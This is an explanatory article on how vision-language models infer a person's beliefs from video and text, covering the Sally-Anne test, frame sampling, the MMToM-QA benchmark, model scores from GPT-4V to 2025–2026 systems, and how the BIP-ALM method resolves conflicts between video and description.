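# How vision-language models judge beliefs from video and text, and what happens when the two conflict

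## Judging a belief from a video and a written description

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or intends. For example, anyone who sees a housemate going through coat pockets will guess that the housemate has lost something and thinks it may be in a coat. A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Since about 2024, researchers have tested these models on the same kind of judgement. They give the model a video of a person acting in a scene, often with a written description of it, and ask what the person believes. The description may agree with the video, add to it, leave things out or contain errors.

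### The Sally-Anne test

The standard test of belief judgement comes from child psychology. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised it in 1983, and *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a version simple enough for autistic children to take. Psychologists call it the unexpected-transfer test, or the Sally-Anne test after its two characters. Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. The tester then asks where Sally will look for the chocolate when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. Children tend to get this right from about age four, and younger ones tend to pick the box.

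Moving the chocolate makes it possible to tell whether a child is tracking Sally's belief or reporting where the chocolate is. If Anne never touched the chocolate, a child who answered "the basket" could be doing either. Once Anne has moved it behind Sally's back, a child who tracks Sally's belief still answers "the basket", while one who reports the real location answers "the box". Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace this argument to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others. *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* describes the typical error in the same terms, with the child combining what Sally wants with where the object really is and leaving out what she believes.

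A belief is true if it matches the actual state of the scene and false if it doesn't. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by whether the belief is true or false, and also by order. "Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order.

Bloom and German argued that psychologists should stop treating the test as a measure of theory of mind, and part of their argument also applies to machines. To pass, a child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. A mistake at any step produces a wrong answer. Three-year-olds even fail a variant about an out-of-date photograph, which involves no beliefs. An experimenter can therefore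 learn little from a failure, though Bloom and German consider a pass informative.

A model can answer every question of the Sally-Anne type correctly, without any reasoning about Sally, by always naming the place where the object started. True-belief questions, in which Sally stays and watches the move, reveal this shortcut because it gives the wrong answer. These questions can be difficult in their own right. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* deals with children who are old enough to pass the false-belief test but fail the true-belief version, which looks easier.

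### How video and text reach the model

Leading language models now routinely pass written Sally-Anne tests, in which the relevant events are already selected and described. With a video, the model has to identify those events from frames, and it receives fewer frames than a viewer might expect.

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a family of fully open models. Software samples the video at two frames per second. A vision encoder cuts each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what is there. A connector then pools every three-by-three block of patches into one visual token, a vector in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives these tokens interleaved with timestamps written as ordinary text, followed by any subtitles. At test time Molmo2 takes at most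 384 frames, which at two per second covers a little over three minutes. The software spreads the 384 frames over longer videos, so a ten-minute video yields one frame about every 1.6 seconds.

*Penguin-VL* (2026) likewise joins frames, timestamps and text in a single sequence, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes placing a text timestamp before each piece of video. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also covers an older alternative, in which visual features enter the language model at selected layers. It warns that compressing video to reduce the token count can erase small objects and short events. This matters because belief questions often depend on a small object. LLaMA-VID, one of the systems in the survey, reduces a frame to as few as two tokens.

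In the common single-sequence design, the model receives the frames, the description and the question as one sequence of tokens. This format does not mark either source as more reliable. Fusion, the step that merges information from video and text into one account of the scene, happens during the language model's ordinary processing unless researchers build a separate procedure for it.

Frame sampling can drop the decisive moment of a video before the model processes it. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) argues that if the sample misses the evidence, the question has no determinate answer, whatever the model. For *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 questions about momentary events in videos and timed the decisive events for 300 of them. Of the 609 intervals they marked, 87.7% lasted a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of all the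 questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, with no further gain at 8 or 16. People answered 84.3% correctly on a sample of the questions.

Giving a model more frames only partly solves the problem. Human reviewers checked the frames that open-weight models had received at eight per second and judged the evidence sufficient for at least 278 of 300 questions. The models still got only 21% to 32% of those questions right. A model can therefore answer wrongly because it lacked a frame it needed or because it misread the frames it had, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

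Belief questions are also difficult because they depend on stretches of video in which nothing happens. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) reports an experiment that gave models frames centred on each true event and dropped the rest. On a bouncing-ball task, exact-match accuracy rose from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. On a task about an object that switches between states, Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy fell from 36.8% to 6.3%, because the dropped frames had shown which state persisted between switches. Sally's absence is also a persisting state, while any glance back through the doorway would be a momentary event, and a model may need frames of both to judge what she believes.

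According to Google's documentation, all Gemini models by default load a video in a single pass at one frame per second. Several recent Flash models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model picks the segments to load and adjusts the frame rate to the question. Readers can learn little from a benchmark score for such a model unless the experimenter reports which mode was used.

### Three facts behind a belief

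Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, split the Sally-Anne judgement into two steps: working out who perceived what, and working out what each person therefore believes. They tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, on written stories and conversations. The models identified the perceivers fairly well, with an average accuracy of 0.78 on the stories and 0.93 on the conversations. Even when given the correct list of perceivers, the models did worse on false beliefs than on true ones. So the models did not reliably infer what Sally thinks from the fact that she missed the move.

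The stories in that experiment came from ToMi, a text benchmark built on the assumption that everyone in a room perceives everything that happens there. This assumption can fail in video, where a person may stand in the kitchen with her back turned or a cupboard door may block her view. For video, it therefore helps to distinguish the state of the scene, what the agent did, and what the agent could perceive.

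In a video, Maria puts her keys in a kitchen drawer and goes upstairs. Tom moves the keys to a bowl. Maria comes back down to fetch them, and the video ends after she takes a few steps towards the drawer. She still thinks the keys are in the drawer. If the video came with a written description containing one error, a reader who trusted the description would answer as follows.

| Error in the description | Where are the keys? | Where does Maria think they are? |
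|---|---|---|
| None | Bowl | Drawer |
| State: Tom put the keys in a coat pocket | Coat pocket | Drawer |
| State: Tom never touched the keys | Drawer | Drawer |
| Perception: Maria watched Tom move the keys | Bowl | Bowl |
| Action: Maria came back and headed for the bowl | Bowl | Probably the bowl |

An error in the description about the state of the scene can leave the correct answer about Maria's belief unchanged, provided that it concerns something she never saw. A model could accept the claim that the keys are in the coat pocket and still score full marks on the belief question. The version in which Tom never touched the keys is worse for an experimenter because it turns Maria's false belief into a true one. "The drawer" is still the right answer, but a model can reach it just by reporting where the description puts the keys.

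The error about perception instead changes what Maria thinks and leaves the keys where they are. If Maria watched Tom, she has no obvious reason to walk towards the drawer, so a careful reader might start to doubt the description.

Actions are a different kind of evidence because they don't cause Maria's belief. Her steps only suggest what she believes, and only if we assume she wants the keys. If she came down for a spoon, her walk to the drawer doesn't show where she thinks the keys are. This is why the table lists only "probably" for an error about an action.

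### Repetition, complement, omission and contradiction

A description can stand in four relations to the video, and the relation holds fact by fact. One description may contain all four.

- Repetition: the description gives a fact that the video also shows.
- Complement: the description supplies a true fact that the video does not show, such as the contents of a closed drawer, and the video supplies others.
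- Omission: the description is silent about something the video shows.
- Contradiction: the description asserts something that the video shows to be false.

These definitions compare the description with the full video, but the model receives only sampled frames. If Tom drops the keys into the bowl in half a second, and no sampled frame shows the move or the keys in the bowl, then a sentence that puts them in his coat pocket contradicts the video but not any frame the model receives. The description is then the model's only evidence of where the keys are, but an answer of "coat pocket" would still look like text reliance, the tendency to answer from the description even where the video would support a different answer.

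Omission is the hardest of the four to interpret. If a description lists what is in a kitchen and does not mention a cupcake, a reader may conclude that there is no cupcake, or only that nobody mentioned one. Logicians call the first reading a closed-world assumption and the second an open-world one. An example in *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) depends on the closed reading. The description lists water glasses, a bottle of wine, a condiment bottle and a bag of chips in the kitchen cabinets, and puts a cupcake in the microwave. The researchers infer from this that the cabinets hold no cupcakes. That is fair when a description reads like an inventory, but a passing remark about a wine glass on the table would hardly show that there were no plates there.

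Whether the video and the description conflict can depend on whether the description is read as complete. Suppose the video shows a cupcake inside a cabinet, and the description lists the cabinet's contents without mentioning the cupcake. The open reading allows for omissions, so a model should add the cupcake to its account of the scene, but the closed reading treats the list as complete, so the description contradicts the video. A model that answers "no cupcake" may have failed to use the video, or it may have treated the list as complete and given it more weight than the video.

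When a description doesn't say whether someone saw an event, readers tend to assume that they did. The ToMi stories require this assumption, since everyone in the room is supposed to see everything, although readers must more or less assume that an object the stories don't mention is absent. Similarly, "Tom moved the keys while Maria was in the kitchen" invites the conclusion that Maria knows, but the video may show her facing the sink, so she might not have seen him do it.

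### Text-only, video-only and combined conditions

To find out what each source contributes, researchers ask the same question, with the same answer options, under three conditions: with the description alone (text-only), with the video alone (video-only), and with both (combined). Jin and colleagues introduced these conditions in the first theory-of-mind benchmark to pair video with text.

If accuracy is higher in the combined condition than in either of the others, having both sources helped on average, but the model may not have fused them. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each. The model can answer 40 of them from the description alone and a different 40 from the video alone, and it guesses whenever it cannot answer from the sources it has. It scores about 70 in each single-source condition and about 90 with both sources, although it never combines a fact from the video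 with a fact from the text. Evidence of fusion has to come from questions that cannot be answered from either source alone.

Equal scores in the text-only and combined conditions are ambiguous too. The model may have ignored the video, the video may have only repeated the description, or it may have helped on some questions and hurt equally on others. *Frame Differential On-Policy Self-Distillation for Video Reasoning* (2026) reports mixed effects of this kind from adding frames. On 500 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.6% with up to sixteen frames and 42.8% with four, but on 8.0% of the questions a sparser sample gave the right answer where the larger one failed. Extra evidence can raise the average while causing errors on individual questions, so comparing answers question by question is more informative than comparing total scores.

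A large drop in score when the video is removed is good evidence that the video matters to the score, but weaker evidence that the questions contain no other cues. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) reports that one model lost 54 percentage points without video on a test of human actions, and cautions that cues in the wording and format of the questions may remain. In the Moment-Video experiments, removing the video lowered six models' scores by between 9 and 21 points. Such figures should be reported with the guessing rate, because random guessing would score 50% on two-option questions.

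Taking a source away can also change which answer is reasonable. If only the video shows Maria leaving the kitchen, a text-only reader who assumes she stayed will say she thinks the keys are in the bowl. That answer is wrong according to the answer key, but it is a sensible inference from the text alone. The low text-only score therefore reflects the missing fact more than any failure to reason about beliefs.

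When every description is accurate, none of the three conditions can show which source a model follows when the video and description conflict, because the model never has to reject either one to answer correctly. An experimenter has to keep the video the same and add an error to the description to test this.

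## MMToM-QA: the same questions with text, video or both

Jin and colleagues introduced the text-only, video-only and combined conditions for the MMToM-QA (multimodal theory-of-mind question answering) benchmark. It has 134 videos of a simulated person searching an apartment for everyday objects, and 600 questions about what that person believes or wants. Each question comes with a video clip, a description and two possible answers. Neither answer is certain, so the model must pick the more likely one, and guessing scores about 50%.

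The researchers made the videos in VirtualHome-Social, a household simulator, where a planning program chose each of the person's actions based on their goal and beliefs. The simulated person could see everything in the same room except the contents of closed containers. A second program worked out which combinations of goal and belief could explain the person's actions so far. It ruled out any combination that contradicted what the person had seen or would have led the planner to act differently. Each question pairs an answer that this program ruled out with the correct one, which fits how the planner behaves.

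The descriptions come from the same simulator. Templates turned its record of objects and actions into plain sentences, and GPT-4 reworded them, with instructions to keep the meaning. Each description lists the apartment's contents, room by room, and what the person did.

### Seven types of question

There are 100 questions of each belief type and 75 of each goal type.

| Type | What happens | Correct answer |
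|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | The person is about to open a container, and the object in the question is inside | Thinks the object is inside |
| 1.2 False belief | The person is about to open a container, and the object in the question is not inside | Thinks the object is inside |
| 1.3 Long-term belief tracking | The person walked past a container without checking it, kept searching elsewhere and has not gone back | Thinks the object is not inside |
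| 2.1 Goal with a true belief | The person has left one object where it was and is walking towards a container that holds another, still unseen | Wants the unseen object |
| 2.2 Goal with a false belief | The person is walking towards a container, and the question states that they think a certain object is not in it, though it is | Wants the other object |
| 2.3 Goal after an updated belief | The person opens a container and closes it without taking anything | Wants something that was not in it |
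| 2.4 Goal with future actions | The person is walking to a nearby container, on a path that could also lead to a more distant one | Wants the object in the distant container |

In one false-belief question from the benchmark, Jennifer is in the living room and about to open a cabinet. The cabinet holds six things, including wine, chips and a remote control, but no cupcake. The question asks what Jennifer thinks if she has been trying to get a cupcake. The right answer is that she thinks there is one in the cabinet, because otherwise she would have little reason to open it.

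Jennifer's false belief is an expectation about a cabinet she has not looked into, and the evidence for it is her action. In the Sally-Anne test, by contrast, someone moves an object while Sally is away. The word "if" in the question also matters, because the simulated Jennifer may have been looking for something else. In that case she never held the false belief, and the answer only describes what she would have to think for her behaviour to make sense.

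### What the description and the video each supply

In one example from Jin and colleagues, the video shows a person close to a microwave but not what is in it. The description includes the fact that there is a cupcake in the microwave, but not how close the person is. Suppose the person wants a cupcake. Someone who only watched the video might guess that the person will try a cabinet next. A reader of the description would expect the person to walk to the microwave, without knowing that they are already there. Someone with both facts would naturally predict that the person will open the microwave, which is what happened.

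The video can also show what a person ignored. In another example, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table and leaves it there, which is a good reason to think she isn't looking for a wine glass. The description mentions the glass and lists the cabinets she visited, but omits that she walked past the table.

The text describes actions from the whole clip, so it repeats much of what the video shows, but it mostly omits spatial facts, such as what the person passed and which way they were facing. This matters most for long-term belief tracking. One of those questions asks whether Charles, who wants a salmon, thinks there is one in the fridge. In the text, he checks two kitchen cabinets and then moves towards the dishwasher. The answer depends on the fact that he passed the fridge, which the text omits.

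### Accuracy by condition

For the human baseline, Jin and colleagues recruited 180 people online and tested them on 120 of the questions, with five people answering each question in each condition. They also tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, and GPT-4, which received only text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Type | People, both | People, text | People, video | GPT-4V, both | GPT-4V, video | GPT-4, text |
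|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.1 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 97.0 |
| 1.2 False belief | 96.7 | 95.8 | 64.3 | 13.0 | 34.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.3 Long-term tracking | 100 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 59.0 | 39.0 | 77.0 |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | 90.0 | 85.8 | 58.5 | 56.0 | 54.7 | 48.0 |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 42.7 |
| 2.3 Goal, updated belief | 83.3 | 65.0 | 76.7 | 4.0 | 48.0 | 2.7 |
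| 2.4 Goal, future actions | 88.9 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 42.7 |
| All questions | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

People did best with both sources, but the benefit varied by question type. On the short-term belief questions (types 1.1 and 1.2), adding the video to the description didn't improve scores, because the description already identifies the container the person is about to open and the answer needs little else. On long-term tracking, people scored 81.3% from the description, 86.4% from the video and 100% with both. The video also helped a good deal on questions about goals. The figures for each type are rough, since the sample included only about 15 to 20 questions of each.

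GPT-4V scored 44.0% with both video and text and 46.0% with video alone. (The paper's scores by question type average 45.0% with both, one point above its overall figure.) A two-point gap on 600 questions could easily be chance. GPT-4V also received only eight frames per clip, out of an average of 1,902, so its low video-only score may reflect the missing frames more than its ability to judge beliefs.

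The 48.0% for text alone comes from GPT-4, so we can't tell from the table how GPT-4V would score without the video, or whether adding frames caused the drop from 48.0% to 44.0%. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4 received captions in place of the video. It scored 40.5% with the captions alone, 48.0% with the description alone and 56.2% with both. The second source therefore improved the same model's accuracy, which rose from 12% to 37% on false beliefs. But captions are already text, so GPT-4 never had to interpret a frame.

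### Taking the contents of a container for the person's belief

Given both video and text, GPT-4V correctly answered 94% of true-belief questions but only 13% of false-belief questions. Random guessing would almost never score that low on 100 two-option questions, so the model was almost certainly choosing the wrong answer systematically. Jin and colleagues think it understood from the text where things were, but confused this with what the person believed.

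That explanation fits the numbers well. A model that always looked up the container's contents in the description and gave them as the person's belief would score 100% on true beliefs and 0% on false ones. If there is wine in the fridge, it would correctly answer that Elizabeth thinks there is, but if there is no cupcake in the cabinet, it would wrongly answer that Jennifer thinks there is none.

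The video-only scores also support this. Without the description, GPT-4V scored 64% on true beliefs and 34% on false ones. Adding the description raised the true-belief score by 30 points and lowered the false-belief score by 21. It also lowered the score on questions where the person opened a container and closed it again (type 2.3), from 48%, which is about chance, to 4%. In one of these questions, Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips and shuts it without taking them. She presumably doesn't want the chips, but a model that bases its answer on the cabinet's contents will answer that she does.

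For this benchmark, a prompting method called SymbolicToM cut the description down to the sentences that mention the relevant objects, and GPT-4 answered from those. If the cupcake is the relevant object, the list of what is in Jennifer's cabinet is removed because it doesn't include a cupcake. With this method, GPT-4's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 12% to 61%. The increase is consistent with the full inventory having caused errors, although the shorter text may have helped in other ways. The method scored 0% on type 2.3 questions, where the relevant object is in the container and the sentence about the container's contents would therefore remain.

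The scores don't show why the models read the descriptions this way. GPT-4V may have failed to separate belief from reality, or it may have assumed that Jennifer knows what is in her own living-room cabinet. The description doesn't say that she doesn't know. People evidently didn't make that assumption, since they answered 95.8% of these questions correctly from the same text, and it is hard to reconcile with her walking up to the cabinet for a cupcake. But a person who did make it would give the same wrong answer as GPT-4V without confusing belief with reality.

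The gap in accuracy between true-belief and false-belief questions also appears when people, rather than the simulator's planner, control the simulated person. For a smaller test set, three people steered the simulated person through two new apartments. On this set, GPT-4V scored 93.4% on true beliefs and 36.8% on false ones.

### Answers that need no theory of mind

For both true and false beliefs, the correct answer is that the person thinks the object is inside. A model that always gave this answer would get all 200 of those questions right without using the video or the inventory. High scores on both types are therefore weak evidence that a model can judge beliefs, but failing one type and passing the other, as GPT-4V did, is quite informative.

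This shortcut fails on the long-term tracking questions, where the correct answer is always that the person thinks the object is *not* inside. It would score 0% on those 100 questions and 66.7% on the belief questions overall. GPT-4V (55.3%) and GPT-4 (62.0%) both scored lower than that, while GPT-4 with captions reached 73.0%.

A slightly better rule would work for all three types. It answers "inside" if the last container in the list of actions is the one in the question, and "not inside" otherwise. Elizabeth is preparing to open the fridge and Jennifer is about to open the cabinet, and each is asked about in connection with that same container. Charles is heading for the dishwasher, but the question is about the fridge. The rule gives the right answer in all three cases, and the definitions of the types suggest that it nearly always would. It is partly sound, since walking up to a container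 is real evidence about what someone expects to find there. But it gives the right answer about Charles without any evidence that he passed the fridge, so a perfect score on long-term tracking would not show that a model had used the video.

Questions about goals with a false belief (type 2.2) are similar. Each question names an object that the person thinks is not in the container, and the right answer is always the other object. When Jin and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's text-only score on this type rose from 42.7% to 100%, while its score on type 2.3 fell from 2.7% to 0%. The examples may have revealed this pattern, since a model that had learned to reason better about goals should have improved on both types.

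### What the person saw, and whether the text is accurate

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* that viewers cannot tell from an MMToM-QA video alone whether the protagonist saw an object such as a plate. A model might therefore answer rightly or wrongly for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind.

The objection is sound, but it applies to some questions more than others. In the simulator, the person sees every uncovered object in the room, but a viewer who watches someone walk past a table has to guess whether they looked at it. The description doesn't help, because it lists objects and actions, not what the person noticed. For example, if Emily never saw the wine glass, we can't infer anything about what she wants from her leaving it on the table. The objection applies less to Jennifer's question, which is about a closed cabinet she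 is about to open. The answer depends on where she is going, whatever she has seen along the way. People scored 93.0% overall, so the uncertainty can't have misled them often. They may have assumed that a person notices what is in front of them, which matches the simulator's rule.

Jin and colleagues report no cases in which a description contradicts its video. Both come from one record, so an error would most likely enter when GPT-4 rewords the description. The text is inconsistent with itself in one published example, where the kitchen inventory lists an oven and no stove, but the list of actions has James opening and closing a "stove". A careful reader will work out that he probably opened the oven, but a program that matches names could treat the stove as a separate container. The only conflicts between video and text that the researchers discuss arise when their own inference method,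 BIP-ALM, extracts the wrong information from the video. BIP-ALM then keeps the information from the text.

MMToM-QA therefore tests repetition, complement and omission. It has no deliberate contradictions, and GPT-4V's errors on false beliefs did not come from trusting a false description. In Jennifer's case, GPT-4V drew the wrong conclusion about her from a true inventory.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

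Later models have done much better on the belief questions, at least from text. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that reason at length before answering. Given only the text description, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 55.6% overall and DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5%. On false beliefs, o3-mini scored 47.6% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.2%, against 12% for GPT-4. Both still did far better on true beliefs, at 83.1% and 92.0%.

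Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, also worked from the descriptions. They asked general-purpose models to reason step by step, then tried the same models with PDDL-MIND, a program that tracks the scene. A model first translates the description into a formal planning language. The program carries out the actions one at a time, rejects any that are impossible, and records where everything is and what the person has seen. The model then answers from that record.

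| System (text only) | Belief | Goal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, step by step | 70.6 | 42.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 85.3 | 43.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step by step | 93.3 | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| Kimi K2 with PDDL-MIND | 80.3 | 68.7 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o with PDDL-MIND | 91.0 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with PDDL-MIND | 92.7 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| People | 91.0 | 74.0 | 82.5 |

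The overall figures are not quite comparable because the step-by-step averages give goal questions more weight. With equal weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score 72.4% without the program.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 93.3% on beliefs is about level with people who read the same kind of text. The paper does not split this score by type, but if the three types counted equally, the model must have scored at least about 80% on each, including false beliefs. So by 2025, a model that read the description and never saw the video had largely stopped making GPT-4V's characteristic error. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.5% on goals, barely better than guessing, until it had the program's record to work from.

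Yi and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can parse a story and keep track of the scene, and that belief reasoning is a smaller part of the difficulty. GPT-4o scored 77.4% with the events translated into formal notation but no checked record, and 88.3% with the record. This is good evidence that keeping track of events is hard for these models. But the record also includes what the person has seen, and working that out is arguably part of judging beliefs, so the program may be doing some of the theory of mind as well as tracking events.

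A model can still make the older kind of mistake when the record is correct. In one reported failure, Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and leaves it there. GPT-4o had all of this in the record but still answered that she was looking for chips.

Far fewer of the new results involve the video. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used information from both the video and the description, but they converted it to text first and gave every system the same text. GPT-4o scored 44.0%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 48.0% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 50.8%. Their method, which uses GPT-4o to estimate which beliefs and goals would best explain the person's actions, scored 75.5%, though Yi and colleagues list it at 83.0%. GPT-4o's 44.0% is well below the 61.4% it got from the description alone in the table above, but the two experiments also used different prompts, so the gap doesn't show that information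 from the video lowered its score.

The specialised system of Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues also compares possible beliefs and goals by how well they explain the actions. In the combined condition it scored 81.3%, or just under 82% with a different language model. It scored 77.8% with the description alone, so adding the video raised its score by 3.5 points, compared with 10.5 points for people. A method called UserHarness may have scored higher. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists it at 98.5% on its page *theory of mind reasoning*, which would be above the human score, but the entry does not show which sources the method used.

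None of the three papers tested a general-purpose vision-language model newer than GPT-4V on the videos. Their results show that models have become much better at judging beliefs from an accurate description, but not whether a current model that was also given the video would use it to notice that Charles walked past the fridge.

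## BIP-ALM: a method that keeps the text when the sources disagree

Jin and colleagues also built a method for answering the MMToM-QA questions, called Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models (BIP-ALM). It infers what a person believes and wants by comparing how likely their actions would be under different beliefs and goals. Psychologists and AI researchers call this inverse planning because planning goes from beliefs and goals to actions, while this inference goes from actions back to beliefs and goals.

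Models like GPT-4V combine video and text inside the network, where the process is hard to inspect. BIP-ALM combines them in a separate step, with an explicit rule for conflicts, so we can work out in advance how a false description would affect its answers.

### Turning frames and sentences into one record

For each frame, the software takes a segmentation map, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to. It combines this map with a depth map and the camera's position to build a coarse three-dimensional model of the room, then estimates a box around each object. The result is a scene graph in which each node is an object or the person. Nodes for containers also record whether the container is open or closed. A link between two nodes means that one thing is inside the other or that they are close together.

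GPT-4 separates the text into the contents of the apartment, the person's actions and the question, and rewrites each in a fixed format. A sentence about an apple in the fridge becomes the predicate In(apple, fridge), a short formal statement that is either true or false of the scene. The question becomes two hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief. In Jennifer's question, both hypotheses have a cupcake as the goal, but one has the belief In(cupcake, cabinet) and the other has its negation.

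The fusion step converts the scene graphs into predicates and combines them with those from the text to describe the apartment's initial state. It then matches the actions in the text to those in the video and divides the video into one interval per action. At each interval, it updates the state with any new predicates from the matching frame. When Emily opens a cabinet, for example, her position comes from the video and the cabinet's contents from the text. The result is a single sequence of states and actions.

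### Comparing two explanations of the same actions

BIP-ALM next estimates what the person knew at each step. It first assumes that the person considers an object equally likely to be in any location. It then updates the estimate using the part of the merged state that the person could observe. In this estimate, a closed cabinet therefore remains a possible location for the cupcake until the person opens it.

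To choose between two answers, the method calculates the odds of one hypothesis against the other:

$$
\frac{P(g_1, b_1^t \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t})}{P(g_2, b_2^t \mid s^{1:t}, a^{1:t})} = \frac{\pi(a^t \mid g_1, b_1^t)}{\pi(a^t \mid g_2, b_2^t)} \times \frac{P(b_1^t \mid \hat{b}^{t-1}, s^t)}{P(b_2^t \mid \hat{b}^{t-1}, s^t)} \times \frac{\prod_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \pi(a^\tau \mid g_1, \hat{b}^\tau)}{\prod_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \pi(a^\tau \mid g_2, \hat{b}^\tau)}
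$$

Here *g* is a goal, *b* a belief, *s* the state of the scene and *a* an action, and *t* is the present step. The policy, π, is the probability that someone with a given goal and belief would take a given action. A hat over *b* marks a belief that the method estimated at an earlier step. The right-hand side multiplies three ratios:

- Latest action: how much more likely the person's current action is under one hypothesis than under the other.
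- Current belief: how well each belief fits what the person knew a moment ago and can see now. If they have just looked into an empty fridge, the belief that it contains a salmon gets a very low value.
- Earlier actions: how well each goal explains everything the person did before.

The formula has no term for how common each goal is, so it treats the two hypotheses as equally likely at the outset.

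The policy takes the most computation, because conventional methods need a planning program or reinforcement learning to obtain it. BIP-ALM instead uses a small language model, either GPT-J with 6 billion parameters or LLaMA 2 with 7 billion. The prompt contains the goal, the state and the places where the person thinks the object might be. The method then uses the probability that the language model assigns to the action the person took. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 20,000 examples from 1,000 other simulated videos, without showing them any questions from the benchmark.

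In one published case, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. The question is whether she thinks there is a water glass inside, assuming she has been trying to get one. The fine-tuned LLaMA 2 assigns opening the microwave a likelihood 1.82 times as high if she thinks the glass is inside as if she thinks it isn't. Her goal is the same under both hypotheses, so her earlier actions favour neither. If her current knowledge fits both beliefs equally well, the odds are 1.82 to 1, and the probability that she thinks the glass is inside is 1.82 ÷ 2.82, or about 65%. The method therefore favours the correct answer, that she thinks the glass is inside, while GPT-4 got the question wrong. The fact that there is no glass in the microwave doesn't count against this answer, because the method compares beliefs by how well they explain her actions.

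BIP-ALM represents the belief that the glass is not in the microwave by crossing the microwave off the list of possible places. It represents the opposite belief by crossing off some other place. If crossing off the microwave makes her action less likely than crossing off anywhere else, the method infers that she thinks the glass could be in the microwave. This is a weaker claim than the answer option that she thinks it is there, but it is enough to choose between the two beliefs.

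Earlier actions matter in questions about goals. In another published case, Karen opens an oven that contains a cupcake and a plate, then closes it. She is more likely to open the oven if she wants a plate, but then she would probably have taken the one inside. Multiplying the probabilities of the two actions gives odds of 1.32 to 1, or about 57%, that she wants a salmon rather than a plate. GPT-4V answered 4% of questions of this type correctly, while BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 answered 72% correctly.

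BIP-ALM scored 68% on false beliefs, compared with 13% for GPT-4V, and 88% on true beliefs. One possible reason for its lower score on false beliefs is that the prompt includes the true state of the scene, although in the formula a person's action depends only on their goal and belief. If the language model uses this information, it may assign a low probability to Jennifer opening a cabinet with no cupcake in it, even when she believes there is one inside.

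### The rule for conflicts

When a predicate from the video contradicts one from the text, BIP-ALM keeps the one from the text and deletes the one from the video. Jin and colleagues reason that visual perception is noisy, so predicates from the video are more likely to be wrong. They add that such a rule could be calibrated to how reliable each source is in a given domain.

Trusting the text makes sense for MMToM-QA, where the descriptions come from the simulator's own record. But the segmentation maps and the person's body poses were also the simulator's ground truth, whereas a household robot would have to estimate both from camera images. The software could still misjudge a box or miss an object that was out of view, but it had the correct label for every visible pixel. Conflicts were therefore probably uncommon, and the text was probably right in most of them. The scores show that the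 rule did no great harm under these conditions, but they don't measure how well it would work with descriptions that contain errors.

BIP-ALM favors the text over the video only when the two conflict. If the description doesn't mention an object in the video, the merged state still includes it, so BIP-ALM doesn't treat the omission as evidence that the object is absent.

A description can also state that a place is empty, because GPT-4's fixed format includes sentences of the form "Nothing is in the cabinet". The scene graph records only which things are inside or close to others, so an empty table just has no links to small objects. If a description wrongly placed a wine glass on an empty table, the video would supply no predicate to contradict it, and the glass would enter the merged state without the rule being applied.

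### A wine glass that the description omits or denies

This example is made up for illustration and doesn't come from a published experiment. Emily walks past a wine glass in plain view on a kitchen table without taking it and goes to a cabinet. We want to know whether she is looking for a wine glass or a cupcake. Each version of the example uses the same video with a different description.

| Description | Merged state | What her walking past suggests |
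|---|---|---|
| Lists the glass on the table | Glass on the table | She probably doesn't want a wine glass |
| Doesn't mention the glass | Glass on the table, from the video | She probably doesn't want a wine glass |
| States that the table is empty | No glass on the table | Nothing about which object she wants |

The video supplies the wine glass if the text merely leaves it out, but if the text falsely says the table is empty, the program deletes the glass from the merged state. BIP-ALM uses that state to work out what Emily saw, so it concludes that she never saw a glass. In that case she would search the cabinets whether she wanted a wine glass or a cupcake. The video still shows her walking past the table, but the method has no record of anything on it, so it can't treat this as evidence that she doesn't want a glass.

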